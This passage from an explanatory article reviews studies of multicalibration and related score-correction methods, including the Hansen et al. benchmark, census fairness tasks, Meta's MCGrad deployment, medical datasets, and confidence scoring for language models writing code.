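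For the disease test, Kim and colleagues used real data on 40,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, with 60 measurements each, but invented the disease, assigning it by a different formula in each of four groups. Older women had the simplest formula, a weighted sum, but they were the smallest group in the training data, and the network did worst on them. After correction, it still misclassified more than a quarter of them. This may be partly because the auditor uses trees, which are poor at fitting weighted sums. Because the disease was invented, the test can show that the loop finds a planted difference between groups, but not that real diseases differ between groups in a way it could find.

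Each test used a single initial model, and Kim and colleagues report no variation across training runs or audit samples.

### Whether a good model needs correcting at all

Later studies mostly test multicalibration, the stricter condition, and compare it with simpler ways of adjusting scores. Platt scaling fits a slope and a shift and applies them to all the scores. Isotonic regression adjusts the scores using a step function that never decreases, fitted to the outcomes. Both methods give people with the same original score the same adjusted score, whatever their group.

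In the largest comparison, *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. They designed none of the algorithms, but one of the researchers helped design the main error measure. This measure smooths the gap between scores and outcomes over neighboring scores, and they report it for the worst of 10 to 20 listed groups. Every method had the same amount of labeled data, so any example held out for the correction could not be used to train the initial model.

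The table gives their results on MEPS, a survey of Americans' use of medical care. The cell algorithm is by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. The game-based algorithms are newer and treat the problem as a game between two players.

| Initial model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Cell algorithm | Game-based algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
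| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

The first three models were already well calibrated, and no correction improved them by more than chance would explain. The cell algorithm improved the last three a lot, as they were not well calibrated to begin with.

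Its score of 0.104 and accuracy of 83.5 percent are the same for all six models, probably because the setting that worked best for the worst group used all the data for the correction and left none for the initial model. According to *MCGrad*, only 16.9 percent of the people in this dataset have the outcome, so answering "no" for everyone would be right for 83.1 percent. The corrected predictor is barely more accurate than that, which makes it almost useless for classifying people. The uncorrected neural network was right for 86.4 percent.

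Results on the other tabular datasets were similar, except on mortgage applications, where correction reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. On the mortgage data, the neural network's worst-group error was lowest when 40 percent of the data was held out for the correction, but its accuracy was then about two points below its highest, which it reached with 10 percent held out.

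Large image and text models improved more. The cell algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases, once from 0.07 to 0.02. Here too, isotonic regression, which takes little compute, sometimes did better. For a language model that flags toxic comments, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the cell algorithm reduced it to 0.043.

These findings are consistent with the 2018 face results. Hansen and colleagues measured calibration rather than misclassification, and a face network applied to unfamiliar photographs is the kind of large model they found worth correcting. They also listed the groups in advance, so their benchmark tests the correction step but provides little evidence about whether an auditor can find a group nobody has named.

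### Eighty tasks with many small groups

Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, used smaller and more numerous groups, defined by race and disability. They predicted employment and income in the ten most populous US states over four years, which gave 80 tasks. Some tasks had as many as 81 groups, and up to 55 of these each made up at most 0.25% of the population.

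Holding out data for a correction takes examples away from the groups that have the fewest. The three researchers therefore combined the correction with Mixup, a training technique that creates artificial examples by averaging the features and outcomes of random pairs of people. They scored each method by averaging the percentage rise in balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, and the percentage fall in the worst group's multicalibration error. Average balanced accuracy fell by at most 1.25 percent, so a score of 10 means that the worst group's error fell by about a fifth.

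| Groups | Task | Multiaccuracy correction | Multicalibration correction | Mixup and multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | Employment | −0.5 | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| | Income | 0.0 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Larger groups only | Employment | 0.0 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| | Income | 0.7 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| Disabled people only | Employment | 0.4 | −15.3 | −29.3 |
| | Income | −2.8 | −17.8 | −11.4 |

Multiaccuracy correction changed little, which is unsurprising given the measure used, because this version shifted all the scores in each listed group by one fixed amount and left errors at individual scores in place. This version was not Multiaccuracy Boost, so the result is not evidence against an auditor that fits trees.

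Multicalibration did harm when disabled people were the only group. In the employment task, combining it with Mixup raised their error by more than half. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the network was already fairly well calibrated for this large and varied group, and that fixed adjustments therefore made its scores worse.

The smallest group had only about 30 people per dataset on average. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), the extended version of the paper, lists a tolerance of 0.01 and score ranges a tenth wide for the correction. Thirty people spread over ten ranges is an average of three per range, too few to show whether a score is right to within 0.01. But the gains do not depend on these tiny groups, since the gains were at least as large when the list contained only the larger groups.

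Hansen and colleagues found no benefit for neural networks on similar census data. Two differences in method probably explain most of the disagreement. Halevy and colleagues chose the version of each network with the best balanced accuracy, which can be high even when scores are poorly calibrated, so their networks had more to correct. They also measured error only in the worst score range of the worst group, however few people were in it, while the smoothed measure gives more weight to ranges with more people.

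### MCGrad on Meta's models

The largest deployment is at Meta, whose own researchers report the results. *MCGrad*, which feeds a model's score back into gradient-boosted trees, ran on hundreds of Meta's models and produced more than a million predictions per second.

On one platform, Meta tested MCGrad on 27 models that already had Platt scaling. It used live A/B tests, which send some of the traffic to each version. The version with MCGrad was significantly better for 24 of the models, and Meta put those 24 into use. On a second platform, Meta compared MCGrad with the existing production model. The table shows the changes in cross-entropy loss and in the average gap between scores and outcome rates, both measured over the whole population.

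| | 120 models, first period | 65 models, second period |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a lower loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Median change in loss | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| Median change in calibration error | −54% | −58% |
| Calibration error, least successful tenth | up 8% or more | up 26% or more |

Meta's researchers inspected some of the models that got worse and mostly blamed engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from clearly different populations. A safeguard that relies on held-out data cannot catch this if those data also come from the wrong population.

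These deployment figures show that the correction usually made a model better overall, which matters to a company deciding whether to adopt it. They are indirect evidence about fairness, because none of them measures error within a subgroup.

Meta still had exact figures for four of the 27 models. In two of them, MCGrad improved a standard measure of how well the scores rank people with the outcome above those without it, by 24 and 33 percent. Platt scaling doesn't change the ranking, so the trees MCGrad added must have learned something about the outcomes that the production models had missed. Retraining those models might also have captured some of it, but the A/B tests did not include retraining.

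### Why Meta's results differ from the 2024 benchmark

*MCGrad* also reports tests on 11 public datasets, and states that they contradict Hansen and colleagues on two points, the strength of isotonic regression and the possible cost in accuracy. Averaged over the datasets, the worst group's error fell by these amounts:

| Method | Large set of automatically generated groups | Short list of named groups |
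|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Single round of shallow trees, given the list | 12% | 51% |
| Cell algorithm, given the list | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

The automatically generated groups are combinations of the available features, and the short list has fewer than 15 groups per dataset. Methods that received the list achieved much or nearly all of MCGrad's error reduction for the groups on it, but they reduced error little for other groups. This is the clearest evidence so far for letting a learner search for the groups. Repeated rounds also helped. When Meta's researchers stopped MCGrad after one round, the worst group's error more than doubled on six of the 11 datasets.

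The amount of data explains much of the disagreement with Hansen and colleagues. The two studies share five datasets of 11,000 to 196,000 people each, while the other six in *MCGrad* have between 616,000 and 3.2 million. Both studies found little to gain on two small datasets, MEPS (the smallest) and credit card defaults, where MCGrad reduced the worst group's error by only 2.8 percent and 4 percent. Its largest reduction, 93 percent, came on a dataset of 3.2 million people.

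The error measure widens the gap because *MCGrad* divides each group's error by its standard error, so the result reflects the strength of the evidence for bias rather than the size of the bias. The same bias scores about 17 times higher on the largest dataset than on MEPS, which has 1/290 as many people. Even a perfectly calibrated model scores about 1.6 in a single group, and more in the worst of many groups. The uncorrected model scored 3.9 on MEPS, so there was little room for improvement. On a huge dataset, a large percentage reduction in this measure may correspond to a small change in anyone's predicted score.

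It is less clear how much the initial model matters. The public tests corrected only logistic regression, which misses combinations of features and so left many errors for the trees to find. But the 27 models in the A/B tests were gradient-boosted trees themselves, and most of them still improved.

The cell algorithm may have performed poorly partly because it needs enough people in every score range. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon warn that a method without these ranges still needs enough data, because its learner has to be more expressive.

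### Health data

Besides the simulated disease, two of Hansen and colleagues' datasets concern health. On the MEPS survey, models that were already well calibrated did not improve. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to train tumor detectors, the cell algorithm reduced the worst group's calibration error from 0.07 to 0.02 with almost no loss of accuracy. The image model is large and its dataset is much bigger than the survey, so this difference fits the pattern in the rest of the benchmark.

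Clinicians have also used the cell algorithm on a real model of COVID-19 mortality risk. Halevy and colleagues cite 2020 work by Barda and colleagues, who applied the algorithm when they lacked individual patient records.

Calibration matters in medicine because doctors and hospitals often base decisions on a score cutoff. If a model gives one group scores that are too low, its members need to be sicker than others before they qualify for treatment. The tests on MEPS and Camelyon17 measured only the scores, so they cannot show how many treatment decisions a correction would change.

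### Confidence scores for language models

A language model's confidence score predicts whether its answer is right, so the same corrections apply. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) proposed two ways to group questions. One clusters questions with similar numerical representations, and the other groups them by the model's answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about each prompt.

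Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, applied the idea to computer code, where tests can show whether an answer is correct. They had three openly available models write ten solutions to each problem in three benchmarks. The initial confidence score was the average probability that the model gave to each piece of its output. They chose the groups in advance, based on the programming language and the length and complexity of the code. They kept all the solutions to a problem in the same part of the data, so that no correction was tested on a problem used to fit it.

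The study tested existing correction methods rather than a new one. The table shows how many times each method beat Platt scaling across eight combinations of model and benchmark. The skill score compares a method's squared error with the squared error from giving every solution the average score. Accuracy is the share of solutions that the rounded score classifies correctly.

| Correction | Better skill score than Platt | Better accuracy than Platt |
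|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with a column for each group | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Logistic regression with a column for each group | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Cell algorithm | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Cell algorithm with larger, overlapping ranges and early stopping | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The two regressions aim only at multiaccuracy, and the linear one did about as well as the best multicalibration method. The original cell algorithm did worse than a constant score in six of the eight cases. Campos and colleagues say it tends to overfit partly because some cells have too few examples, and the version with larger ranges avoids this. Logistic regression beat Platt scaling by accuracy in every case but did worse by skill score in six of the eight, so the comparison depends heavily on the error measure.

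In the largest reported improvement, one model's accuracy rose from 29 to 87 percent. Platt scaling alone raised it to 73 percent, so using the groups added only 14 of the 58 points.

The difference can be much larger for particular groups. When one of the models wrote in the programming language Rust, its scores had a root-mean-square error of about 0.75. Platt scaling, the overall correction, reduced this only to 0.50, so the scores for Rust would still have been badly misleading. The linear regression and the improved cell algorithm both reduced the error to about 0.19.

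All three models date from 2025 and wrote single functions, so the results may not carry over to newer models or larger programs. The method also needs the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of its output, which Campos and colleagues could get because the models' weights were public. A customer whose provider returns only the finished code would need another source for the initial score.
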